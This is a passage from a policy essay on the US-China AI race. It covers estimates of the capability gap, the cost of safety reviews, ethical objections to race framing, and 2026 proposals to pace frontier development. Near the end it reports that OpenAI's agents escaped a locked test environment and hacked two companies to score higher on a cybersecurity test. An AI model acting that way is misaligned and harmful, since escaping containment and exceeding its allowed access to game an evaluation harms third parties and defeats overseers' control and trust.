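Later estimates of the gap vary. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, put it at about 3 per cent in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures may come from different tests, so they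 are not reliable evidence of a trend.

Gaps in test scores are also a poor guide to how long catching up takes. During 2024 the gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. When the best models all approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one is much better at harder work.

An estimate of the gap in months is more useful for deciding whether there is time for a review. The research group Epoch AI and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, have both made estimates from a range of tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills, comparing the best freely downloadable models, which were Chinese, with the best closed ones. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported the results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), by a pseudonymous blogger, made two estimates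 for Kimi K3, using different indexes.

| Who measured | Period or model | What they measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Overall capability | 7 months on average; between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Overall capability, using Epoch AI's method | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
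| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Mostly practical tasks, using the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

The last two rows describe the same model. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index depends on short coding problems and tasks the model carries out as an agent, so the index is a better guide to what customers will notice. Epoch AI's method accounts for how hard each test is. A company worried about sales might therefore see a six-week lead where a defence official sees a five-month lead.

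All these estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. How long Chinese developers will need to match the best American model may matter more. scaling01's central forecasts for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, were 8.6 and 8.8 months, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos from February 24, six weeks before the launch, so comparing public releases can also understate a lead.

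Abiri is right that a particular advance does not stay exclusive for long, but a country's developers can still stay ahead for years. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to 2025 was American. Chinese developers typically matched an American model after about seven months, and by then American developers had a better one.

Suppose the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every four months, the rate scaling01 cites. A country seven months ahead could then automate tasks about 3.4 times as long as its rival could. If it lost six weeks to a review, that advantage would fall to about 2.6 times, which is a real loss but leaves the country well ahead.

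### Why leads shrink, and why they survive

Followers have several advantages. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model and build on it. According to Abiri, about two-thirds of the foundation models released in 2023 had published weights. Researchers who change employers take what they know with them, and they keep the general lessons even if they have signed non-disclosure agreements. In 2022, 47 per cent of top AI researchers had studied at a Chinese university as undergraduates.

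Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has said several times it traced such copying to Chinese labs. Distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was strong in some areas but far behind in exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Nobody outside the labs knows how much it contributes overall.

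Falling costs also help poorer competitors, who can soon afford what only the richest could before. In under two years, the price of running a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (pieces of text).

The United States' main advantage over China is computing power. Abiri cites an estimate that it has about ten times as much for AI. More chips let American companies run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. Abiri doubts that export controls preserve this advantage, citing DeepSeek's success with less powerful chips and a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no harm to innovation. But the study covers companies that make chips, not companies that need them to train AI.

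More recent reporting suggests that the controls may be working. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, attributes a possible gap of up to nine months to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If these measures widened the gap from five months to nine, they would lengthen the American lead by almost three times as much as a six-week review would shorten it, so a government could stay ahead without skipping reviews.

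### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri calls the policy of giving up safety oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". A country removes its rules to go faster, builds a lead, and plans to write better rules later from a position of strength. This makes sense only if three assumptions all hold:

- A burst of speed creates a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase.
- Rules slow developers down enough to affect the race. Abiri confusingly calls this the "Low Drag" assumption, although it is the belief that rules create a lot of drag.
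- Being first adds more to national security than hasty, lightly supervised development takes away.

Abiri rejects all three, but much of the evidence against the idea that rules slow innovation comes from outside AI:

| Evidence | Result | Problem in applying it to reviews of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental rules | Often encouraged innovation, as when California's electric car mandate helped Tesla | The mandate created demand for a new product, while a review delays one |
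| A British programme for supervised trials of financial products | Firms got authorisation 40% faster | The comparison is with ordinary authorisation, not with none |
| American drug approval | Median review time fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months | Ten months is longer than the usual gap between American and Chinese models |
| IBM's standards for data | Checks on outside data took 58% less time | IBM reported its own results, and they concern data, not finished models |
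| A survey of institutional investors | 57% named clear rules as the main source of growth | The question was about digital assets, not AI |

These examples show that an industry can innovate under strict rules and that better procedures can speed up a review. They do not show that a six-week test delays an AI company by less than six weeks. Abiri's claim that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation" may also be too strong, since Abiri cites a review of research which concluded that their effects on competitiveness are generally small.

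The drug example may be the most useful. Review became faster after Congress changed the law so that companies paid fees and the regulator worked to deadlines. The time a review takes depends partly on how much a company chooses to spend on it. An AI company could speed up its own reviews by hiring more testers, agreeing in advance on the evidence they need, and starting before the model is finished.

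Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be costly. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most. But when an industry lags, rules may not be the main reason. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to limited investment capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and obstacles to immigration.

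The third assumption is the hardest to test. Abiri argues that weaker oversight would leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation now, make biological weapons easier to build within a few years, and eventually produce AI that nobody can control. Supporters of faster development reply that a stronger country can deter its enemies. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could even make relations between the great powers more stable.

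The rapid spread of AI that Abiri describes also limits what one country's rules can achieve. If Chinese developers can match an American model in seven months and publish the weights, an American safeguard may keep a dangerous capability from criminals for only that long. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop AISI and CAISI from using it to develop attacks on software. But a seven-month delay would still help if software companies used it to repair the flaws that such a model would find.

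### What China's tests cost

Since 2023 China has required companies to test generative AI before they release it, and at first these tests caused long delays. According to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026), a developer registers its model with the government and asks it thousands of questions about sensitive subjects, from subversion of the state to age discrimination. The model has to answer acceptably at least 90 per cent of the time. Developers also have to screen their training data.

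Some companies waited several months for permission, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Abiri reports that the search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months. Baidu first showed the chatbot in March 2023, and the final rules did not take effect until August, so it spent much of the delay waiting for regulators to settle their requirements rather than testing.

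Approval then became faster. Eleven companies had permission within three weeks of the rules taking effect, and by March 2025 the government had registered 346 services. Abiri says that most leading models were approved within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Sheehan adds that regulators who knew little about the technology in 2022 learned about it from years of meetings with companies, which made enforcement more reasonable.

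Over the same period, Chinese developers largely caught up with American ones. Sheehan does not claim that the rules helped. Skilled researchers, money and computing power mattered much more, and China might have caught up sooner without the tests. China's experience shows only that months of delay at the start did not prevent it from catching up.

China's experience may not apply directly to American companies, for three reasons. China was behind, and it is easier to catch up when someone else has shown what works. The rules covered services for the public, so a company could keep improving a model while it waited for permission to release it. The tests were mainly a form of censorship, so they show the burden of compulsory review but little about whether it makes AI safer.

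### Weeks of review, days between launches

AI companies rarely publish how long their reviews take, so the best figures come from press reports that OpenAI had cut its safety tests from months to days, and from government proposals. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme in which the government tests powerful new models 30 days before their release. Two weeks earlier he had cancelled the signing of a 90-day version because he did not want to endanger the American lead.

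Rival launches can be much closer together than that. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in late May 2026 and Fable 5 twelve days later. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed 30 days after Fable 5, and Kimi K3 a week after that. An extra 30 days of review would have pushed Fable 5's launch to the same day as GPT-5.6 Sol's. A month can determine which leading company has the best product on the market.

Measured against the gap between the two countries, the same delays look smaller. This table uses the shortest, average and longest gaps that Epoch AI found, and assumes that Chinese developers do not pause at all:

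| Length of delay | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 30 days | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| 6 weeks | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| 90 days | 74% | 42% | 21% |

A 90-day wait would use up most of a four-month lead, so Trump's objection to the longer version had some basis. None of these delays would eliminate the lead by itself, but together they could.

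Review delays add up from one release to the next if work on the next model stops during each review. Suppose a company with a seven-month lead releases three models a year and reviews each for six weeks. If it keeps training the next model during reviews, every release comes six weeks later than it would have, and the lead settles at about five and a half months. If all development stops during each review, the company loses 18 weeks a year, and the lead is gone in about 20 months. The difference is smaller if reviewers need the same staff and chips as the next model.

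### When a few weeks could matter

A delay changes who comes first only if a rival launches during it. That is a real possibility when two American companies are both about to launch. The company that waits may lose a lot of money, but the United States still has the technology.

Between countries, a few weeks could matter if there is a threshold beyond which the leader cannot be caught. Nobody knows how far behind China would be when the leader approached it. If China's lag were equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 14 months, a six-week delay just before the threshold would let China cross first about 10 per cent of the time. That would be a serious risk, but it applies only to the model that crosses the threshold. A six-week review of an ordinary release long before then would have little effect on the outcome if training continued during the review.

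Time spent on review would set a developer back most if AI began to improve itself rapidly. At the current rate of progress, the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, so it grows by about 27 per cent in six weeks. If the doubling time fell to two weeks, tasks would become eight times as long in the same six weeks. Even then, a review that covered only public release would delay the developer little, because it could keep using the model for its own research. But the main danger in that period might come from this internal use, and a review that stopped it would lose the developer some of the most valuable weeks of the race.

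## What do ethicists object to in the race framing, and how do its defenders reply?

Ethicists object that race framing can do damage even if nobody is racing, and that it can start the race it describes. They also object that it distracts people from what AI is for and can make a whole people seem like a threat. They say developers use it as an excuse, reasoning that if they don't build a dangerous system, someone worse will. Defenders reply that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it, and that it matters who leads. If they are right, some of these objections are much weaker, but even a real rivalry would not justify suspecting a researcher for having a Chinese name.

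### Danger without a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of talking about a race from those of running one and those of winning one. Talk alone can make people less willing to deliberate. An official who believes that the winner takes everything has little reason to consult the public about AI or share safety research with a foreign laboratory, and may mistake a rival's ordinary research for a hostile programme. Countries that do race also have an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and conflict between them becomes more likely.

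Winning the AI race might not end the danger. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh listed "What if race is won?" among the concerns about a race to AGI, along with safety and conflict. A country with an unassailable lead would have power that no other country could check, and its government could also use the same AI against its own citizens.

Defenders can reply that a warning may be both dangerous and true. An official who believes a rival is close to a decisive weapon has a duty to say so, and keeping quiet would carry its own risks. Talk of a race can also encourage caution. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, argued in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey experiment, Elon Musk's warning about an arms race reduced support for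 military investment in AI.

This is a good defence of people who have evidence for their warning, but not of those who repeat it without checking, and the evidence that China is racing to AGI is mixed. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration. A gentler description might make officials more willing to find out whether a rival would cooperate, though it would not remove the incentives to compete.

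### Telling a rival that it is in a race

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of an AI race takes hold. If Chinese officials keep hearing that only one country can win, they might conclude that the United States will never hold back, and spend more so as not to be at its mercy.

Verity Harding, who directs the AI and Geopolitics Project at the University of Cambridge and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, calls the race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She argues that because nobody knows where the finish line is, the only rule left is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".

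Whether talk can start a race depends on what each side wants. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents countries with a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Some invented values show the difference:

| What happens | Value to a country in a trust dilemma | Value to a country in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 10 | 10 |
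| It races and the rival holds back | 8 | 12 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 2 more than holding back whatever the rival does, so both countries will race and talk of a race does not affect the outcome. In the trust dilemma, a country does best by holding back if its rival will do the same. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so the country should hold back when *p* is above one half. A speech that lowers a government's estimate of *p* from 60 to 40 per cent would therefore make it race, even though neither country's interests had changed.

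The objection therefore relies on the claim that racing while the other side holds back is worth less than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman defend this claim by arguing that a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy. Someone who thinks these risks are small will see a prisoner's dilemma and won't worry much about the language of a race.

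McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, cites a historical precedent from research by Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who found that the American nuclear build-up was largely a response to mistaken beliefs that first Nazi Germany and then the Soviet Union had pulled ahead. But the Soviet Union did go on to build an enormous arsenal, so although the Americans were wrong about who was ahead at the time, they did have a rival.

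The evidence that American talk of a race has changed Chinese policy is thin. Rendall and colleagues support their warning with a magazine essay, not a decision made in Beijing. Eight years before the White House published *Winning the Race*, China announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Chinese officials probably pay more attention to American chip restrictions and data centres than to speeches. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, attributes the rivalry to different views of how the world should be ordered, which new vocabulary would not change.

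Still, officials need some way to judge what a rival's data centres are for, and they may rely partly on what its leaders say. American actions have been mixed. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. American leaders' talk of a race may therefore have made Chinese officials more suspicious, but nobody has shown that it made them race.

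### What the AI is for

People who think of AI as a race may ask who is ahead and forget to ask what they want from AI. Critics of the comparison with the space race object that it presents technology as a contest in which one country's gain is another's loss, puts pressure on governments to regulate less, and puts advanced technology ahead of social problems. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted by Abiri, gave an example of the pressure to regulate less when he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

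Officials can lose sight of these questions without deciding they are unimportant. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an Axios column about private conversations with President Biden's senior officials. The officials talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but every conversation came back to beating China.

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays that develop this objection. In *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle suggests that people mistake a contest between companies for one between countries. The leading AI companies are fighting over market share, so one company's gain may well be another's loss. But a country can benefit from a technology invented elsewhere. Coyle adds that electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, because people first had to find good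 uses for it, such as the washing machine. A country could therefore build the best AI models and still gain less than a rival that used ordinary models well.

Coyle considers the arms race metaphor harmful for most countries other than the United States and China because it makes AI policy look like a choice between the two. She thinks these countries should find out which chips, data and services they depend on, and use government purchases and competition law to reduce the risks of those dependencies.

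Aleksei Turobov objects that the framing also leaves out shared policy priorities. In *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026), he accepts that competition is real and calls it naive to deny this. His team analysed 1,041 policy documents produced over a decade by nine international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. He writes that the usual account of US-China competition would predict incompatible approaches, but the documents had similar priorities, such as accountability, data protection and help for workers.

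Turobov argues that governments could cooperate without adopting identical rules, because different methods can achieve the same thing. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC, for example, emphasises that human officials should keep the final say over decisions made with AI, while ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, emphasises telling people when AI affects a decision about them. Turobov believes both approaches allow people to question and correct the decision.

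However, policy documents are a weak test of agreement, because almost any government can endorse accountability in general and still disagree with others about whether a particular surveillance system is acceptable. The documents also don't show whether members follow them. Turobov has good evidence that governments share a vocabulary and a list of concerns, but much less evidence that they would accept the same limits.

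Other contributors worry about how the framing affects ethical review. Martha Lane Fox, a technology entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, argues that AI companies treat safety and ethics as hurdles, while airlines treat safety as part of the job. Roy Austin, who directs an AI initiative at Howard University's law school, fears a race to the bottom that erodes civil rights. The airline comparison is encouraging, but airlines follow shared international standards, and everyone can see when a plane crashes. The harm from an AI system that unfairly rejects job applicants is much easier to overlook.

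Defenders reply that a country needs capable AI before it can decide how to use it. Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister and one of the collection's own contributors, gives them some support. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, which published the essays, he uses Japan's experience to warn that middle powers lose influence if they are complacent about new technology. Competition also makes AI cheaper, which helps hospitals and schools that could not afford it before.

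Long discussions also carry a risk, because a public debate about the purpose of AI could easily finish after companies had made the main decisions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. He notes that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

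These are good reasons to have a capable AI industry and faster political institutions. But a government could accept them all and still not know whether to spend its next billion dollars on a larger model or on training nurses to use existing ones. An official who cares only about leading the race will choose the larger model, even if patients would gain more from the training.

### A people as the threat

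People who frame AI development as a race often describe the rival as a civilisation or a people instead of a government. McInerney followed eight daily news alerts on AI and US-China competition in 2022 and 2023, and analysed the language of selected articles, mainly from the American media. In one example, Richard Moore, a three-star US Air Force general, suggested that American military AI would be more ethical because "our society is a Judeo-Christian society, and we have a moral compass". In another, a journalist traced China's advantage in AI partly to Confucius and described the "docility" of Chinese citizens.

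McInerney calls this the "Yellow Techno-Peril", after the old racist idea of a "Yellow Peril" threatening the West from Asia. The closest comparison is with the 1980s, when many Americans feared that Japanese companies would overtake their own, especially in cars. In 1982 two men from the car industry beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, to death in Detroit, blaming him for lost jobs. Japan was a democracy and a military ally at the time, so fear of a hostile dictatorship cannot explain the hostility.

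The other main example is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. *MIT Technology Review* found that it had grown to include cases with almost any connection to China, and that 88 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. A programme aimed at Chinese espionage might produce a high percentage even if prosecutors acted fairly, so its widening scope is better evidence of a problem.

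McInerney's examples show that this kind of language exists, but not how common it is, because the study did not count articles or take a random sample. They also cannot show that talk of an AI race causes discrimination. The China Initiative covered many subjects besides AI, and hostility towards Asian Americans is much older than the initiative or talk of an AI race.

Defenders can reply that the Chinese government censors its citizens and watches them closely, and that saying so isn't racist. McInerney accepts that criticism of the government's authoritarianism and violence is legitimate. CPDCS's *How China threat narratives feed anti-Asian racism and how to fight back* likewise separates inflated stories about a Chinese threat from fair criticism of the government. A speaker can make the same distinction by naming the ministry, company or law that causes the concern. Palantir's technology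 chief, Shyam Sankar, did not do this when he told Wall Street analysts, "We are at war with China" (quoted in Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*).

Some critics also object to the milder claim that the race is a contest of values. AI Now Institute's *China in Global Tech Discourse* argues that talk of a "values war" between the two powers implies that the rest of the world has no values of its own. Defenders do not need to make that claim, because they can argue that a democracy would use AI better than a dictatorship without suggesting that either speaks for a civilisation.

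Treating people as extensions of a foreign government can also make a country less competitive. In 2021 three Republican senators proposed denying Chinese citizens visas for graduate study in science and technology. Nearly half of top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, so such a ban would keep out many people an American laboratory might want to hire.

### "If we don't, someone worse will"

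AI developers have used this argument since before the current boom. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which later became public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman reasoned that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They founded OpenAI that year with several others. In 2021 former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic. Written out in full, the argument is:

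1. If we do not build this system, someone else will build it about as soon.
2. They will be less careful than we are.
3. Our taking part will not make anyone else faster or less careful.
4. It is permissible to do something dangerous if the outcome would be no better without us.

Therefore, we may build it.

The argument that someone else would build the technology about as soon is stronger for a company than for a country. If one leading American company stopped, another would probably match it within weeks. If all of them stopped, Chinese developers might need around seven months to catch up, and possibly longer without American models to copy.

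The claim that rivals are less careful is easy to believe and hard to check. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Chinese officials could each sincerely make it about the others, but they cannot all be right.

People most often overlook the claim that joining the race leaves everyone else's behaviour unchanged. Suppose that existing developers have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a more careful company would have a 10 per cent chance. If the careful company joins and has a one-in-four chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 17.5 per cent. But if the added competition makes the others hurry and raises their risk to 24 per cent, the overall risk becomes 20.5 per cent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. In this example, an increase of just over three percentage points in the others' risk cancels the benefit.

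Philosophers have argued mostly about the moral claim, that an action is permissible if the outcome would be no better without it. Jonathan Glover examined it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his examples, a hundred bandits each steal a villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit takes enough for any villager to notice, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that we should count each person's share of a harm even when it is too small to notice. By his reasoning, ten companies that each cut a few days from a safety test cannot excuse themselves by saying that a few days make no measurable difference.

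Glover also wanted people to count indirect effects. A respected scientist who joins a weapons programme, or refuses to, may encourage others to do the same. But he was wary of a principle he took from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might come into the world, but not through him. Glover thought that following this principle strictly could mean caring more about staying blameless than about the people who get hurt.

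Bernard Williams gave more weight to personal responsibility. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams did not think this settled the matter, because George has a special responsibility for what he does and should not have to abandon his deepest commitments whenever someone else would behave worse. A safety researcher who joins an AI company to keep a less careful person out of the job is in a similar position. Critics of Williams reply that George's integrity does little to help the weapons' victims.

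A case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) exposes a different weakness. Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit held that both act wrongly because together they kill someone. If several companies together build something disastrous, the fact that the others would have gone ahead does not excuse any of them.

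Parfit's reasoning gives the companies a shared reason to stop together, though it does not show that a company should stop alone if this would protect nobody. A company that sincerely fears that someone worse will go ahead should want a rule that also binds that competitor. Amodei, for example, has proposed legislation for all frontier companies. If a company cites this fear to justify continuing to build but opposes any rule that would restrain its rivals, it probably has another motive.

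### The case for staying ahead

Many defenders of racing believe that good could come from winning, and do not regard the race as a necessary evil. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI and use it to secure military superiority. In January 2026 he added in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would keep going, and that he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

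The National Institute for Public Policy expects agreements with China to do little to calm the rivalry and to put the United States at a greater disadvantage. As evidence, it cites trade deals from which China has benefited while using its national power to avoid enforcement. Perry World House's collection also describes traditional arms control as badly suited to AGI, but it proposes new kinds of agreement. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign of an arms control deal and believes that only money and physical limits now restrain the companies and the superpowers.

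A country's record of breaking trade deals is a good reason to insist on verification. But cheating on trade makes a country money, while losing control of a powerful AI may harm that country as well as others. Rendall and colleagues add that no country wants its rivals to lose control of such a system either. Rivals can therefore cooperate on some kinds of safety even without much trust. During the Cold War, for example, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

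Defenders reply that if one country is going to have the most powerful AI, it matters whether that country holds free elections and has independent courts. Amodei also argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He worries particularly about swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI that gives strategic advice.

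This condition is hard to enforce because the government that would have to obey it would also be the most powerful. The economist Tyler Cowen, who generally favours rapid technological progress, argues in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026) that the biggest risk is a government that has the strongest AI and "becomes the bad guy itself". He cites the Vietnam War as an example of America using its power badly. The argument from values is therefore strongest for a country whose courts, legislature and press could still stop its leaders after it had won the race.

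The historian Hal Brands, who edited *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), argues that an American advantage would make the world more stable. A review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, points out that one of the book's contributors, Mark Leonard, undermines this argument. He expects AI to become a commodity, "erasing any first-mover advantage". Brands also writes that first movers are eventually overtaken. He could answer that a country can keep renewing its lead, as American developers have done for several years. But stability would then depend on never slowing down for long, which is what worries the critics.

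Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for time to make superintelligence safe. He has a point, since a country only a few weeks ahead could not do this. But a lead improves safety only if the country ahead chooses to use it that way. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American government would, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States pulled ahead.

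Competition attracts investment, and a company with a leading model can afford more safety researchers and give them the most capable system to study. Suppose a company spends 5 per cent of a $10 billion research budget on safety, or $500 million. If competition increases the budget to $40 billion but cuts safety's share to 2 per cent, spending on safety rises to $800 million, but spending on everything else rises from $9.5 billion to $39.2 billion. The public is better off only if the extra safety research keeps up with the extra danger, and nobody knows how to measure that reliably.

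A careful company in the lead may persuade its rivals to be careful too. Within a year of Anthropic publishing its safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar ones. Governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit. Companies can also copy each other's lower standards, and OpenAI's policy has a clause that allows this when rivals are less careful. Anthropic followed its rivals to a lower standard when it dropped its promise to pause.

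### If the rivalry is real

If it became clear that the Chinese government was trying to build superintelligence first, the objection that race framing is self-fulfilling would lose much of its force, because American speeches could not start a race that was already under way. But the speeches could still make the race harder to end by convincing each side that the other would never accept a deal.

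Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that supporters of racing often make: superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and countries put their own survival first. If both are true, racing would be more dangerous, because a country about to lose would have a strong reason to attack before its rival succeeds. Officials who take the stakes most seriously therefore have the most reason to look for a way out of the race.

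Questions about the purpose of AI would also matter less, but only for some systems. A government at war may reasonably put weapons ahead of washing machines. But a contest over superintelligence is no reason to rush out a chatbot for teenagers or software that screens job applicants. Anyone who cites the race to shorten a review of such a product would need to explain how the delay from a full review would help China.

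The objection to treating a people as a threat would still fully apply if there were a real contest with the Chinese government. Such a contest would probably increase suspicion of Chinese researchers abroad and make it more important to judge them by what they have done.

The fear that someone worse will build the system would be better founded for the United States as a whole than for any one American company, because the company that overtakes it might also be American. To justify skipping a six-week review by citing China, OpenAI would have to show that the delay would help a Chinese developer and not just Google.

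## Can rivals slow down for review without losing?

A company that stops for a review may lose its lead to a rival, but not if the rival has to stop for just as long. Suppose one company finishes a model on March 1 and its rival finishes a similar one on March 20. If only the first company spends 30 days on review, it launches on March 31, 11 days after its rival. If both do, they launch on March 31 and April 19, and the first company keeps its 19-day lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, companies cut safety because a rival could win by cutting it further, and a minimum safety standard that binds every company prevents rivals from cutting below it.

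The rule has to cover every serious competitor, though, and each has to be able to check that the others are obeying it. The same delay can also hurt some competitors more than others. A start-up short of money may not survive a wait that a large company barely notices, while whoever is ahead stays ahead. These difficulties came up repeatedly in 2026, as employees, executives and governments looked for ways to slow down together.

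### A letter from the staff

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* reported that senior executives had signed it (Nolan, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

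The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the tools to be ready in case they were needed, and did not ask their employers to slow down at once. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms, saying that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

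Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why more than a thousand worried employees might not be enough to slow their own companies. Each company may prefer a general slowdown but may still lose if it slows down alone. The employees' letter did not say who would decide when to slow down, or how anyone would verify that a company had done so.

### Amodei's two proposals

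In September, Amodei (2026) suggested an answer to the second question in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it kept its safety promises. Regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

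Amodei wanted to slow AI development without halting training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers backed the call, but policymakers around the world were divided.

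*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, admit embedded evaluators, and submit to testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. The government could block a model's release, or a company's internal use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the next generation. The wait addresses the danger of a company using an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which reviews before public release can miss.

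Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. It also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

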